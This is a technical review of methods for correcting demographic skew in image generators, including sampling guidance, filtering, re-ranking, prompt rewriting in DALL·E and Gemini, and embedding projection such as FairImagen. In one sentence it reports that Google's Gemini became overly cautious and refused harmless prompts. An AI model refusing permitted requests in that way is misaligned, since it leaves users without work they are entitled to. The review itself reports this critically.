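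An operator without a classifier for an attribute cannot filter on it directly. In *Fairness in Generative Modeling*, Zameshina, Teytaud and colleagues (2022) tried to restore ethnic groups that had become rarer in GAN output by balancing the images on features from a network that recognises facial expressions. Across 18 set-ups, the worst-served group rose on average from 57% to about 60% of its target share. Balancing on features closely related to ethnicity worked far better, but this requires knowing which attribute to protect.

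### Building Jeffrey's rule into sampling

Jeffrey guidance, the method that Razafindralambo and colleagues propose, aims at the same distribution as a filter without discarding anything. At each sampling step, the system estimates what the finished image will look like and passes that estimate to an attribute classifier. It then computes

W = Σ P(a | estimate) · q(a)/p(a)

where P(a | estimate) is the classifier's probability for group a. The ratio q(a)/p(a), known as a density ratio, is the same one that sets the cost of a filter. The sampler adds the gradient of log W to its usual step, multiplied by a scale λ, and so moves the image towards groups that are too rare.

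In the first fairness experiment, an unconditional face generator trained on CelebA-HQ produced 30% men. For an equal target, the ratios are about 1.7 for men and 0.7 for women. When the classifier is undecided, the gradient pushes the face towards looking male. When it is almost certain, small changes to the face hardly change W, so the image stays much the same. At λ = 1, the rule as written, the share of men rose only to 41%. It reached 52% at λ = 2 and 89% at λ = 8.

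Razafindralambo and colleagues compared Jeffrey guidance with drawing a gender at random for each image and steering fully towards it. The random method came slightly closer to parity, at 51% men, but altered more of the images. Its FID was 24.3, against 21.6 for Jeffrey guidance and 22.3 without correction. FID measures the distance between the feature statistics of generated and reference images, and researchers read a lower value as better quality. The gap in FID may not reflect a visible difference in quality, however, because in the same paper, guidance aimed at the features behind FID cut the score on FFHQ from 20.1 to 12.9 with almost no visible change to the pictures.

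The other experiment tried to remove the link between age and gender. In the uncorrected output, 95% of the women but only 48% of the men looked young. The target share for each combination of age and gender is the product of the two separate shares. Women made up 74% of the images and young people 82%, so young women should make up 74% × 82% = 61%. These targets leave the overall shares of men and of young people unchanged.

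| | Young among women | Young among men | Young overall | Correlation | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 95% | 48% | 82% | −0.54 | 22.3 |
| λ = 1 | 89% | 58% | 81% | −0.35 | 22.6 |
| λ = 3 | 72% | 72% | 72% | 0.01 | 23.6 |
| λ = 5 | 50% | 81% | 59% | 0.28 | 25.2 |
| Exact Jeffrey's rule | 82% | 82% | 82% | 0 | |

At λ = 3 the correlation is gone. Razafindralambo and colleagues call the changes in the overall shares minor, but the share of young people fell by 10 points when it should have stayed the same. The guidance is approximate because it evaluates the classifier on one blurry average of the possible finished images instead of averaging the classifier's output over all of them. Raising λ compensates for the weak guidance but no longer follows the rule, so an operator has to find the right value by generating images and measuring the results.

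A filter would have been a strong alternative to guidance on these two tasks. It would need to generate about 1.7 images for each one kept to reach gender parity, and about 3.3 to separate age from gender, and it would meet both targets exactly apart from classifier errors. Guidance is more useful when a group is so rare that a filter would have to discard many images, but neither experiment tested that case.

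### Quotas and running counts

A filter that treats every image as an independent draw leaves the make-up of each set to chance. With an equal target, one in eight sets of four portraits will show only one gender. Quota selection instead takes exactly two women and two men from the pool, so every user sees the target shares. If 8% of the pool are women, this requires about 25 draws per set, or 6.25 per image, which is roughly the same as with the independent filter.

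Quotas are a poor choice when the images will be used as statistical data, because they make sets more even than random samples. Jiang and colleagues showed this with sets of 50 faces for testing face-recognition systems. Two random faces from 16 equally common groups belong to the same group 6.25% of the time, but in a set with quotas this falls to about 4.4%. Same-group pairs produce most of the false matches, so the quota sets gave HiDream a false-match rate of 4.7% when the true figure was 6.4%.

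If users request one image at a time, the operator can keep a running count across requests. *Runtime Monitoring and Enforcement of Conditional Fairness in Generative AIs* (2024) describes "fairness shields", which track how long each group has been absent from images of a given concept, such as successful business leaders, and intervene before the gap exceeds a limit. The limit guarantees a minimum share but not a target share, so a group that must appear once in every five images may still stay at 20%.

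These works offer little evidence from products. The shields have one qualitative example, on the GLM-4 tool. Fu and colleagues mention that some commercial systems filter their output but report no test of one. Neither work reports how close a deployed filter comes to its target or how many images it discards.

A balanced set of images can also become skewed when someone selects from it. *DebiasPI* (2025), whose method adjusts prompts until a series of images matches a demographic target, describes a newsroom editor choosing from a diverse set of athlete images. The editor's choices then determine the demographic mix that readers see.

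### Re-ranking by quality

Many systems generate several candidates and return the one that scores highest for quality or fit to the prompt. This can create a demographic skew even if nobody intends it. Zameshina and colleagues found that 4.6% of the faces StyleGAN2 generated were Black. When they searched over 40 candidates per image to optimise a technical quality score, the share of Black faces fell to zero and the share of white faces rose from 72% to 81%.

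Today's scorers are often reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences between images. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) tested five of them on images that differed mainly in the subject's race or gender. Each consistently scored certain groups higher, and two popular ones, HPS and ImageReward, generally ranked white subjects highest. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found a bias towards attractive faces regardless of the image's caption.

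Re-ranking magnifies such preferences. Suppose two groups are equally common among the candidates and a scorer always ranks one above the other. Picking the best of four candidates then returns the lower-ranked group only when all four belong to it, which happens about 6% of the time. An operator can prevent this by choosing the group first, according to the target, and comparing scores only within that group. The scorer then does not affect each group's share, though it may still favour lighter skin or conventional good looks within a group.

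Letting the user choose among candidates is a weaker remedy. If 8% of images show women, four candidates include at least one woman 28% of the time, and nine do so 53% of the time. How the system picks the candidates also matters. Zameshina and colleagues tried keeping only candidates that no other candidate beat on every quality score. In 8 of 12 set-ups, 16 candidates chosen this way served the worst-off group less well than a single ordinary image did. Independent runs, or candidates chosen to look as different as possible, were more reliable.

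### Editing the perceived group

Editing changes the group shown in an existing picture, so the system discards no images and can add groups that the generator never produces. If 8% of the images show women and the target is an equal split, the editor has to turn 42 of every 100 images from men into women. Editing is also less sensitive to classifier errors than filtering. If the 95% accurate classifier from the earlier example chooses which images to edit, and every edit succeeds, the output contains 46% women, compared with 31% for the filter. The filter does worse because it discards most of the correctly labelled men but keeps all the men mislabelled as women, who then make up a larger share of its output.

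An image-editing model can encode a portrait as a vector, shift the vector in the direction of an attribute and generate the picture again. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* used one such model, a Diffusion Autoencoder, to make 16,000 variants of 100 CelebA-HQ portraits by changing one of 40 attributes, such as pale skin, at a time. Jiang and colleagues describe DiffusionWorldViewer, an interactive tool from 2023 that shows users the demographic make-up of a model's output and lets them edit the output towards a different make-up.

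Edited images do not follow Jeffrey's rule. Editing a picture of a male engineer to show a woman keeps his pose, clothes and workplace, whereas filtering selects from the women engineers that the generator draws on its own. Keeping these details is an advantage if the generator gives women less professional settings, but a drawback if the details look wrong on the new person.

The edit may also change more than the person's demographic group. In the uncorrected CelebA-HQ output, women were about twice as likely as men to look young, so an editor that learned its gender direction from similar pictures could also make people younger when it changes men to women. This is called entanglement. To check for damage from the editing process alone, a user can request the group that the picture already shows and look for any change to the face, background or sharpness. Keeping the same face matters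 less for an invented person than for a recurring character or an uploaded photo.

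## Adding demographic words to the prompt

An operator can influence what a generator draws by naming a group in the prompt, whereas filters and editors work on pictures it has already drawn. For example, a generator that shows women in only 8% of its pictures of "an engineer" will usually show a woman for "a female engineer".

### The procedure

The system first checks whether the prompt will produce a person and which demographic attributes it leaves unspecified. For example, "a Black teacher" specifies race but not gender. For an unspecified attribute, the system draws a group at random from the target distribution and adds it to the prompt, so "a photo of an engineer" becomes "a photo of a female engineer". It then generates the image from the new prompt. With several attributes, it can draw a combination such as "Black woman" from a joint target distribution. For a set of images, it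 can fill quotas instead of drawing each group independently.

Suppose 8% of the generated engineers are women and the operator wants an equal split. Half of the prompts name a woman and half name a man, and the generator depicts the named gender 95% of the time and the other gender otherwise. Women from the first half then appear in 47.5% of all images, and errors in the second half add 2.5%, so 50% of the images show women. The calculation doesn't use the original 8%, so the operator doesn't have to measure it first. This method also needs to generate only one image for each one it keeps, while an exact filter would need 6.25 on average.

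The mistakes cancel only if they are equally common in both directions. If half the prompts said "male" and half said "female", and the generator always produced a man for "male" but produced a woman for "female" only 80% of the time, women would make up 40% of the output.

Prompts that the system fails to catch do more harm. If it inserts a word into only half of the prompts, the other half stay at 8% women, and the overall share is 29%. With c for the fraction of prompts that receive a word,

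share of women = c · 50% + (1 − c) · 8%

The operator could bring the total to 50% women by making women 92% of the people in the half that the system catches. But the two halves would then be skewed in opposite directions, and an audit that pooled them would miss this.

Adding a demographic word can also change more than the group shares. Unlike a filter, it changes the prompt, so "female" in "a female engineer" may affect the clothes, age or setting in the image.

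### Naming a group or asking for fairness

Instead of naming a randomly drawn group in each prompt, an operator could add a general request for fairness to every prompt, such as "Please avoid gender bias." Fu and colleagues tested both approaches on 100 occupations with Stable Diffusion 3, to compare them with FairImagen, their correction to the prompt embedding. The table gives their normalized fairness scores, on which 1 means equal shares. Fit to the prompt is a CLIP score from the gender test.

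| Prompt | Gender score | Race score | Fit to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.167 | 0.193 | 0.785 |
| With a general request to avoid bias | 0.292 | 0.266 | 0.755 |
| With a named group | 0.732 | 0.444 | 0.766 |

The gender scores correspond to splits of about 92 to 8, 85 to 15 and 63 to 37. The general request improved the score less than a quarter as much as naming a gender did, and it reduced the fit to the prompt slightly more. Naming a gender also beat FairImagen itself, which scored 0.56.

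The difference makes sense because these generators learn from captioned images, and a caption with the word "woman" usually belongs to a picture of one. Few captions contain a request to avoid bias, and the images that have such captions don't show any particular kind of person. A balanced mix is also a property of a set of images, while the generator draws each image without access to the others. Any single portrait of a man is compatible with a balanced set. Repeating a prompt with the same request added gives the generator the same embedding every time, so any variety still has to come from the starting noise. If the system instead randomly picks a group to name in each prompt, the variety comes from that random choice, and the operator controls how often each group is picked.

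Race was harder to balance than gender, with a score of only 0.444. Twelve images cannot be divided equally among five racial groups, but the most even split possible would still score 0.875. The shortfall may come from the generator or the classifier, as with the gender score.

Fu and colleagues treat naming groups in the prompt as an upper bound rather than a practical alternative, because someone has to write a suitable prompt for each image by hand. That objection is much weaker now that a language model can write the prompts.

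### Leaving the choice of attributes to a language model

*FairT2I* (Sakurai and Sato, 2025) instructs a language model to list every attribute that a prompt leaves open and the image generator is likely to fill in, along with all the values each attribute could take, such as "male", "female" and "non-binary" for gender. The system then picks a value at random and appends it to the prompt as a label. "A portrait photo of a computer programmer" might become "a portrait photo of a computer programmer, gender: non-binary".

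The random choice can follow any target. Sakurai and Sato propose weighting each group by its real-world share raised to the power 1/T, where the operator sets the temperature T. At T = 1 the draws match labour statistics, and as T grows they approach equal shares. If women hold 30% of the jobs in an occupation, T = 2 would give about 40% women. Their experiments used only equal shares.

Sakurai and Sato generated images with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and compared two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Twenty people rated grids of nine images on a scale from 1 to 5. For occupations, the diversity rating rose from 2.79 without correction to 3.92 with GPT-4o and 3.75 with DeepSeek-V3. The image quality rating stayed near 4.0. The rating for fit to the prompt fell from 4.08 to 3.79 with GPT-4o and 3.93 with DeepSeek-V3, so the added labels seem to have caused the images to lose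 a little of what the prompt described.

Sakurai and Sato also estimated group shares by comparing each picture with reference images of 54 combinations of ethnicity and gender. In the uncorrected output, 86% of CEOs most resembled the references for white men, if the overlapping labels "White" and "Caucasian" count as one group. With GPT-4o, this share fell to 24%. GPT-4o usually listed seven races and three genders, though, and equal draws from those lists would make only about 5% of CEOs white men. The generator may have failed to depict some labels, or the comparison may have misclassified some pictures.

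The results for nurses show that the correction's effect depends heavily on the language model. Without correction, at least 95% of the nurses resembled the references for women. GPT-4o's labels raised the share of men to at least 45%, but with DeepSeek-V3 at least 94% were still women, probably because DeepSeek-V3 often left groups off its lists. It listed only "male" as a possible gender for 21 of 131 occupations and only "female" for 14. A group missing from the list can never be selected, so the pictures reproduce the language model's stereotype. An operator can avoid this by fixing the list of groups in advance and using the language model only to decide whether an attribute is open.

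For the prompt "inspiration", which mentions no person, GPT-4o listed genders, races, ages and professions, and the resulting pictures no longer reflected the prompt. Sakurai and Sato blame their instruction to the model, which included a list of demographic attributes as an example.

### From DALL·E 2 to current products

OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a correction of this general kind in July 2022. OpenAI applied it "at the system level" when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter", but did not explain what the correction did. OpenAI reported that users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. This ratio does not give the actual shares, but it implies that at most about 8% of users said so before the change.

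OpenAI disclosed more about the next version, DALL·E 3. In ChatGPT, the language model GPT-4 wrote the prompts for DALL·E 3, which made it easy to add demographic words. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), people in images from an early trial tended to be white, young and female. OpenAI then tuned ChatGPT's instructions so that it described people more diversely when the user hadn't specified their traits. It called this "grounding" the prompt.

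OpenAI evaluated the rewritten prompts by checking whether ChatGPT changed the ones it should and how often it added each race and gender. This measures the coverage c in the formula above, but not whether the generated images follow the prompts. Tuning the instructions raised a combined score, which is meaningful only for comparing set-ups, from 60.8 to 64.0. Adding a second language model to revise the rewritten prompts raised the score to as much as 77.1, but OpenAI launched with the 64.0 version because the second step made the system slower and more complex.

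Early versions of ChatGPT also changed prompts that needed no correction, sometimes adding people to scenes or giving human traits to things that weren't human. An added word can also change how other people in the picture look. OpenAI generated a concert scene with a female violinist and a male guitarist. When the prompt described the guitarist as Asian, the violinist tended to look Asian too, but describing him as African had no such effect. A system that specifies a demographic group for one person may therefore have to specify one for everyone in the scene.

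A ChatGPT rule that assigned ancestries to people with "EQUAL probability" may not have lasted long. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Vincent Conitzer and Derek Leben described the rule in instructions from December 2023 and found it gone a month later. Later figures in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) fit this account. The addendum compares DALL·E 3 with its successor, 4o image generation, on prompts such as "a doctor" and "a happy person".

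| Prompts for one person | DALL·E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| Classified as white | 90% | 67% |
| Classified as Black | 0% | 19% |
| Classified as East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| Prompts that gave more than one gender in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |

ChatGPT was still passing prompts to DALL·E 3 in this test, so an effective rule for drawing ancestries equally would have resulted in images with far fewer white people. DALL·E 3's successor, which is not a diffusion model, was more varied in most respects, but for 54% of the prompts all 20 tries still showed a single gender. OpenAI planned to improve the successor through further training, partly by adding more diverse examples, and so moved away from corrections that don't change the model's weights.

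OpenAI's two newest system cards give no demographic shares and do not mention demographic changes to prompts. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes a "thinking mode" that uses reasoning and web search to develop a basic prompt into a finished image. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) reports tests for sexual, hateful, violent and political content. Balestri's audit offers some indirect evidence about the previous version, GPT Image 1.5. That model produced 97% white people, so it can hardly have been choosing races with equal probability for those prompts.

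Google has also offered prompt rewriting, but its stated purpose was to improve image quality. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a language model that adds detail to prompts for Imagen 3 and Imagen 4. The rewriter was on by default, but developers could switch it off. Google discontinued the Imagen endpoints on 30 June 2026 in favour of Gemini image generation, according to a developer note on cljdoc, a documentation site.

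### Prompts that imply a group without naming one

In February 2024, Google launched image generation in its Gemini app, and about three weeks later it paused images of people. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) lists Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings among the images that caused the outcry. Users also complained that Gemini seemed to refuse to show white people. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called the results "completely unacceptable" in a note to staff and promised better launch processes and evaluations.

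Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range." The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan did not say whether the tuning involved adding words to prompts, so inserted words may not have caused the failure.

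Insertion can easily produce the same failure, though. The DALL·E 2 rule applied to any prompt that described a person without specifying race or gender. "A firefighter" meets that condition, and so does "a German soldier in 1943", so a system that checks only for demographic words would pick a race at random for both. Raghavan set a stricter standard, writing that Gemini should follow the prompt when it specifies a type of person or places people in a particular historical or cultural context.

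Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how much such corrections reduce historical accuracy. Each of their 756 test cases consists of a historical event, a type of participant, and the participants' actual races or genders. A language model compiled the races and genders from Wikipedia, and two human annotators found about 93% of a sample correct. Wan and colleagues then asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 for pictures of the participants, with and without a phrase such as "from diverse racial groups", and used FairFace to classify the faces.

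The table shows DALL·E 3's results for race. The first column gives the percentage of FairFace's seven racial groups that the picture correctly included or left out. The second gives how many more groups, on average, were in the picture than in the historical record.

| Prompt | Groups correct | Surplus groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| With the diversity phrase | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| With the phrase and a language model's own knowledge | 66.1% | 1.5 |
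| With the phrase and facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 1.0 |

The diversity phrase made the pictures less accurate, but the original pictures were not very accurate either. Some of the surplus groups in the original pictures may be FairFace errors, since misclassifying one face in a crowd can add a group. The differences between rows are therefore more reliable than the values themselves.

Wan and colleagues report an average loss of 11% in accuracy and an average rise of 182% in divergence from the true level of diversity. The second figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it averages rises of 50% and 63% for race with rises of about 300% for gender. DALL·E 3's original pictures were already close to the record on gender, so a small absolute change produced a large percentage rise. One of the two gender results also exactly matches a Stable Diffusion result, which suggests a copying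 error, but the other shows a similar rise.

These phrases are general requests for diversity, the kind that worked poorly in Fu and colleagues' test. They had a clear effect on DALL·E 3 here, probably because each picture shows several people, so a single image can be diverse. Picking a race or gender at random for each portrait and naming it in the prompt might distort history more, because the choice would ignore the context.

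The last two rows of the table show the remedy that Wan and colleagues propose. Before the image is generated, a language model uses either its own knowledge or retrieved Wikipedia passages to identify who took part in the event, and the system adds the resulting facts to the prompt. With Wikipedia, the images were more accurate than those from the original prompt. The test favours this method somewhat, because Wikipedia supplied both the added facts and the correct answers. The test also covers only events with a historical record, so it does not measure how often the same check would leave an ordinary prompt such as "a firefighter" uncorrected because most firefighters are men.

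In Fu and colleagues' smaller test with the medieval blacksmith, the Pope and the King of France, naming a gender in the prompt put some women in these roles, as expected of a method that ignores context. The people in FairImagen's images remained predominantly male, and Fu and colleagues credit it with preserving associations that the prompt justifies. Three prompts are limited evidence for that claim. FairImagen also corrects less strongly than naming a group does, and a weak correction will leave any strong association partly intact, whether it comes from history or from a stereotype about today's firefighters.

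OpenAI runs a similar check on its products, using prompts such as "the founding fathers" that should give the same demographics every time. DALL·E 3 produced the expected demographics in 92% of images and 4o image generation in 97%. 4o was also more diverse on open prompts, so variety and historical accuracy can improve together, at least when the provider retrains the model.

### Changing what the user wrote

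Many people also object that the system changes their prompts without telling them. A user who gets an unwanted picture can't tell whether their own wording, the generator or an inserted word caused it, and may try several times to fix the wrong thing. An illustrator who needs the same character in ten scenes may get a different ethnicity in each. OpenAI conceded in 2023 that automatic rewriting may alter a prompt's meaning, carry biases of its own and go against a user's preferences.

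Rewriting prompts measurably worsens results for people who know what image they want. In *As Generative Models Improve, People Adapt Their Prompts*, 1,891 people wrote prompts to reproduce target images. Automatic revision removed 58% of DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2 on this task, according to Popular AI's summary. The study tested rewriting in general, so it does not show how much of this loss comes from adding demographic words.

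One reply to the objection is that leaving the prompt alone is not neutral either. If a user asks for a picture of an engineer without naming a gender, the generator will follow its training data and show a woman 8% of the time. OpenAI argues similarly that images contain many details the user never specified and that the model should reflect a relevant range of possibilities. This answers the complaint that the system decides something the user left open, but it does not justify hiding the decision.

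Showing people the rewritten prompt removes the secrecy, and it takes little extra work because the system already has the text. OpenAI's programming interface returns it in a field named revised_prompt, as Popular AI notes. Google Cloud's rewriter returned the new text only if the original prompt had fewer than 30 words, so people who wrote long and presumably exact prompts could not see what had changed. Both systems return the text to the developer who calls the generator, and people using the developer's app see it only if the developer chooses to display it.

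Users also need a way to undo the change. Naming an attribute in the prompt should be enough to override the added words, and OpenAI says its model should follow explicit attributes even when the result is historically inaccurate. When users don't name one, the simplest control is an off switch. Google provided one for its rewriter but warned that turning the rewriter off might reduce image quality. If a system adds lighting, composition and ethnicity in a single rewrite, users have to accept all of it or none, so demographic words should have their own switch. Opting out weakens the correction overall. If 30% of users opted out in the example with 8% women, women's share of all images would fall from 50% to about 37%, though the remaining skew would be only in those users' images.

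A context check, such as the one Wan and colleagues tested, reduces the number of insertions that users would want to undo. It cannot settle cases such as the medieval blacksmith, on which users will disagree. Showing users the inserted words before generation would let them change or remove those words without first generating an unwanted picture.

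## Altering the prompt's embedding

The denoising network receives a prompt only as vectors. Adding "female" to "an engineer" changes the picture by changing those vectors, so a system can also alter them directly, without changing the user's words. This allows finer control than words do. For example, the system can add half of what the word "female" would add, or average the word's effect over many occupations so that it carries less of what is specific to female engineers. It can also remove gender information, which is hard to do in words because "an engineer of any gender" still mentions gender. However, people cannot read an altered vector, so a service cannot show users the change as it could with a rewritten prompt.

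### Removing a group direction

Suppose embeddings had only two coordinates, and the text encoder placed "a male engineer" at (7, 1), "a female engineer" at (−1, 7) and "an engineer" at (5, 2.5). The step from the female to the male engineer is (8, −6). Scaling this step to length 1 gives a gender direction u = (0.8, −0.6). A prompt's gender score is its component along u, which is 5 for the male engineer and −5 for the female engineer. The score for "an engineer" is 2.5, so the prompt leans male even though it doesn't mention gender.

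Projection removes this component by subtracting the score times u. For "an engineer", this is

(5, 2.5) − 2.5 · (0.8, −0.6) = (3, 4)

The other two prompts also end up at (3, 4). A user who asks for "a female engineer" would then get the same embedding as one who doesn't mention gender. In *BioPro*, Lin, Ma and colleagues (2025) therefore require that a correction preserve any gender the prompt names. In their version for image captioning, they project an embedding only if its gender component is small, because a large one usually means the gender is explicit.

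A gender score of zero does not mean that half the images will show women. Lin and colleagues point out that a caption can say "a person", but a picture has to give that person some appearance. Projection may make the usual gender less likely but still more likely than the other. One reason is that the denoising network is itself skewed because it learned from skewed pictures. In *LightFair*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) retrain the text encoder instead of editing its output. They found that the network amplifies the skew already in the embedding.

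In the example, suppose the generator draws a man whenever the sum of three numbers is above zero: the prompt's gender score, 1 for the network's own lean towards men, and a random amount from the starting noise with a standard deviation of 2. At a score of 2.5, 96% of the engineers are men. Projection sets the score to 0, which is neutral, and lowers this to 69%. An even split would need a score of −1, so BioPro includes a calibration step that shifts embeddings past neutral, towards the rarer gender.

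The generator may also produce an in-between face from a neutral embedding. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) shows film directors who look more gender-neutral after projection and presents this as effective debiasing. An operator who wants half the directors to be women would consider it a failure.

### How FairImagen estimates and removes the directions

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so the group directions have to be estimated from examples. For FairImagen, Fu and colleagues wrote a small set of prompts, such as "a lady playing computer" and "a Black man riding a bike", and labelled each with a group. The text encoder turns each prompt into one vector per token (a word or part of a word). FairImagen averages these into a single pooled vector per prompt, then takes the mean of the pooled vectors in each group.

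FairImagen next chooses which directions to keep. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions along which the data vary most, so that the projected vectors stay as close as possible to the originals. FairPCA, which Kleindessner, Donini and colleagues (2023) developed in *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*, also requires the group means to coincide after projection. FairImagen turns this requirement into a penalty:

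minimise −Tr(PᵀΣP) + λ · ‖BP‖², subject to PᵀP = I

The columns of P are the directions to keep, Σ is the covariance of the pooled vectors, and each row of B represents one group's mean. The first term rewards directions that preserve much of the variation among prompts. The second, weighted by λ, penalises directions along which the group means are large. The means must be measured from the overall mean, as in the original FairPCA, or the penalty would also remove what all the groups have in common.

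Giving the groups equal means does not always remove all group information. If each group's vectors followed a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, equal means would make the groups indistinguishable. With other distributions, a nonlinear classifier might still separate them.

To correct a new prompt, the system multiplies the prompt's pooled vector and token vectors by PPᵀ. It does not change the null prompt's embedding, which some other corrections shift.

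Finally, FairImagen adds noise to the pooled vector along a group direction:

E″ = E′ + ε · δ · ν_g

E′ is the projected pooled vector, ν_g is the mean of group g minus the overall mean, and ε is a strength that the operator sets. The system draws δ at random from the components of group g's labelled prompts along ν_g, so the size of the shift varies about as much as it does among real prompts. Fu and colleagues illustrate the purpose of this noise with two generated images of male firefighters. The firefighter generated with noise has a beard, while the one generated without it is clean-shaven and, in their view, looks overly neutral.

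### What FairImagen achieved

Fu and colleagues tuned FairImagen on 20 occupations, then tested it on Stable Diffusion 3 by generating 12 images for each of 100 others. The table gives the scores before and after correction. The group score is the normalized one, on which 1 means equal shares. The CLIP score measures fit to the prompt, and the MUSIQ model rates how good an image looks.

| Attribute | Group score | Fit to the prompt | MUSIQ |
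|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.167 → 0.560 | 0.785 → 0.771 | 0.574 → 0.541 |
| Race | 0.193 → 0.389 | 0.785 → 0.760 | 0.574 → 0.536 |
| Age | 0.165 → 0.412 | 0.783 → 0.742 | 0.572 → 0.558 |

Naming a group in the prompt beat FairImagen on gender and race, but naming an age group scored only 0.210, about half FairImagen's score. Prompt wording is therefore not always the upper bound that Fu and colleagues take it to be.

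FairImagen's lead over the other methods is less clear when they correct gender alone. A method that swaps gendered words for their counterparts scored 0.547, which is effectively a tie because FairImagen's score varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.02. The lead is much larger when the methods correct gender and race together. FairImagen then scored 0.537 on gender, while the best other method, excluding naming groups in the prompt, scored 0.40.

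The operator can adjust the number of directions to keep and the noise strength ε. Fu and colleagues varied the number of directions from 200 to 2,000. Keeping fewer generally improved the balance between groups but reduced image quality and fit to the prompt, probably because the discarded directions held both leftover demographic information and other content. Raising ε from 0 to 1 also improved balance but moderately reduced quality and fit.

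The noise seems to be more than a finishing touch. In a separate comparison, projection followed by noise in random directions scored 0.167 on gender, while projection followed by noise along the group directions scored 0.455. Without the projection, the score was 0.136. The projection therefore seems to achieve little unless the system also pushes the embedding towards particular groups. Similarly, in the engineer example, neutral embeddings still produced 69% men.

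The balance of groups in the labelled prompts also matters. When Fu and colleagues varied the noise for firefighters over a wide range, negative values gave mostly men and large positive values gave mostly women, but the switch came slightly above zero. They attribute this offset to the labelled prompts, which described more men than women. An operator can avoid it by writing the same number of prompts for each group.

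Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön later tried FairImagen on pictures of two to four people. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the share of the largest racial group fell from 71% to 54%, but in FLUX.1-dev it stayed at 81%. They projected only the pooled vector and left the token vectors unchanged. In FLUX, the token vectors carry the wording of the prompt, so this test is weak evidence against the full method.

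### Why FairImagen combines gender and race

Fu and colleagues compared FairImagen's combined groups, such as "Asian woman", with two alternatives. One removes gender and then race in separate projections. The other removes both in a single projection, with gender and racial groups listed separately.

| Method | Gender score | Race score | Fit to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.076 | 0.136 | 0.819 |
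| Gender, then race | 0.106 | 0.345 | 0.771 |
| One projection, attributes listed separately | 0.227 | 0.345 | 0.799 |
| One projection, combinations as groups | 0.429 | 0.325 | 0.792 |

Using combinations nearly doubled the gender score of the next best method, with little loss on race. Fu and colleagues explain that the alternatives discard too much of the prompt's content. This could be true of the two-step method, whose images matched the prompt least, but not of listing the attributes separately. The mean for women is an average of the means for Asian women, Black women and so on, so making all the combined means coincide also makes the means for men and women coincide. With two genders and three races, listing the attributes separately removes up to three directions, while using combinations removes up to five. The advantage may instead come from the noise, because using combinations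 lets the system push an image towards "Asian woman" in one step.

When both attributes were corrected, the images for the prompt "Generate a photo of a face of a CEO" became more diverse, but their backgrounds and style became less consistent. Fu and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the stronger noise.

### Adding a group direction

A system can also leave the group information in the embedding and add more of it. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026) do this in *Embedding Arithmetic*. They subtract the embedding of a prompt such as "a doctor" from that of "a female doctor", repeat this for ten occupations, average the differences and scale the result to length 1. The new embedding is

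e′ = e + α · v

where v is the averaged direction and α the strength. They store 14 directions in a table: two for gender, four for race and eight for their combinations. For each image, the system draws a direction according to the target distribution and adds it. In FLUX.1-dev, they change only the pooled vector from CLIP and leave the vectors from the second text encoder, T5, as they are.

Averaging the direction over occupations was essential. With a direction computed from "mechanic" alone, 96% of carpenters were still men. A direction from "childcare worker" alone also failed to balance flight attendants. A single occupation's direction can include that occupation's own associations with gender, and averaging over ten occupations reduces them.

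The directions for "male" and "female" are positively correlated rather than opposite, perhaps because adding either word stresses that the picture shows a person. The sum of the separate directions for "black" and "female" is close to the direction for "black female", with a cosine similarity above 0.87. For most combinations, adding separate directions and using the combined one produced the intended group at rates within 3 percentage points of each other.

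The strength (α) needed to change the gender depends on the occupation. Carpenters switched from male to female at α ≈ 0.75, but nurses switched from female to male only at about 1.5. Above 3, the pictures stopped resembling the occupation. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön nevertheless used α = 1.25 for all four occupations in their main test. They call these occupations unseen, but one of them, mechanic, was also among the ten used to find the directions. They generated 100 images per occupation and reported the entropy of the group shares. Converting the entropy back gives roughly the following shares for the more common gender when they used the combined directions.

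| Occupation | FLUX.1-dev, before | FLUX.1-dev, after | SD 3.5 Large, before | SD 3.5 Large, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 89% | 56% | 99% | 56% |
| Mechanic | 99% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Flight attendant | 92% | 56% | 100% | 88% |
| Nurse | 100% | 82% | 100% | 72% |

The correction worked well for the male-dominated jobs, but nurses remained strongly skewed, as did flight attendants in one model. The result for nurses is expected, since the strength was fixed at 1.25 and they need about 1.5. Racial balance improved for every occupation. The entropy for race, which is 1 when all four groups are equally common, rose from 0.08–0.47 to 0.79–0.98.

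Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön checked that the pictures still showed the right job by asking three visual question-answering models whether the person was, for example, a nurse. The average probability of "yes" never fell by more than 0.08. The results were less favourable in their later test on group pictures, where the CLIP score for fit to the prompt fell from 0.321 to 0.236 in FLUX.1-dev, although it hardly changed in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Human raters also judged which of two images matched the prompt better. They chose images from a newer method, which steers each person separately, in about 89% of comparisons with embedding arithmetic but only 46% of comparisons with uncorrected images.

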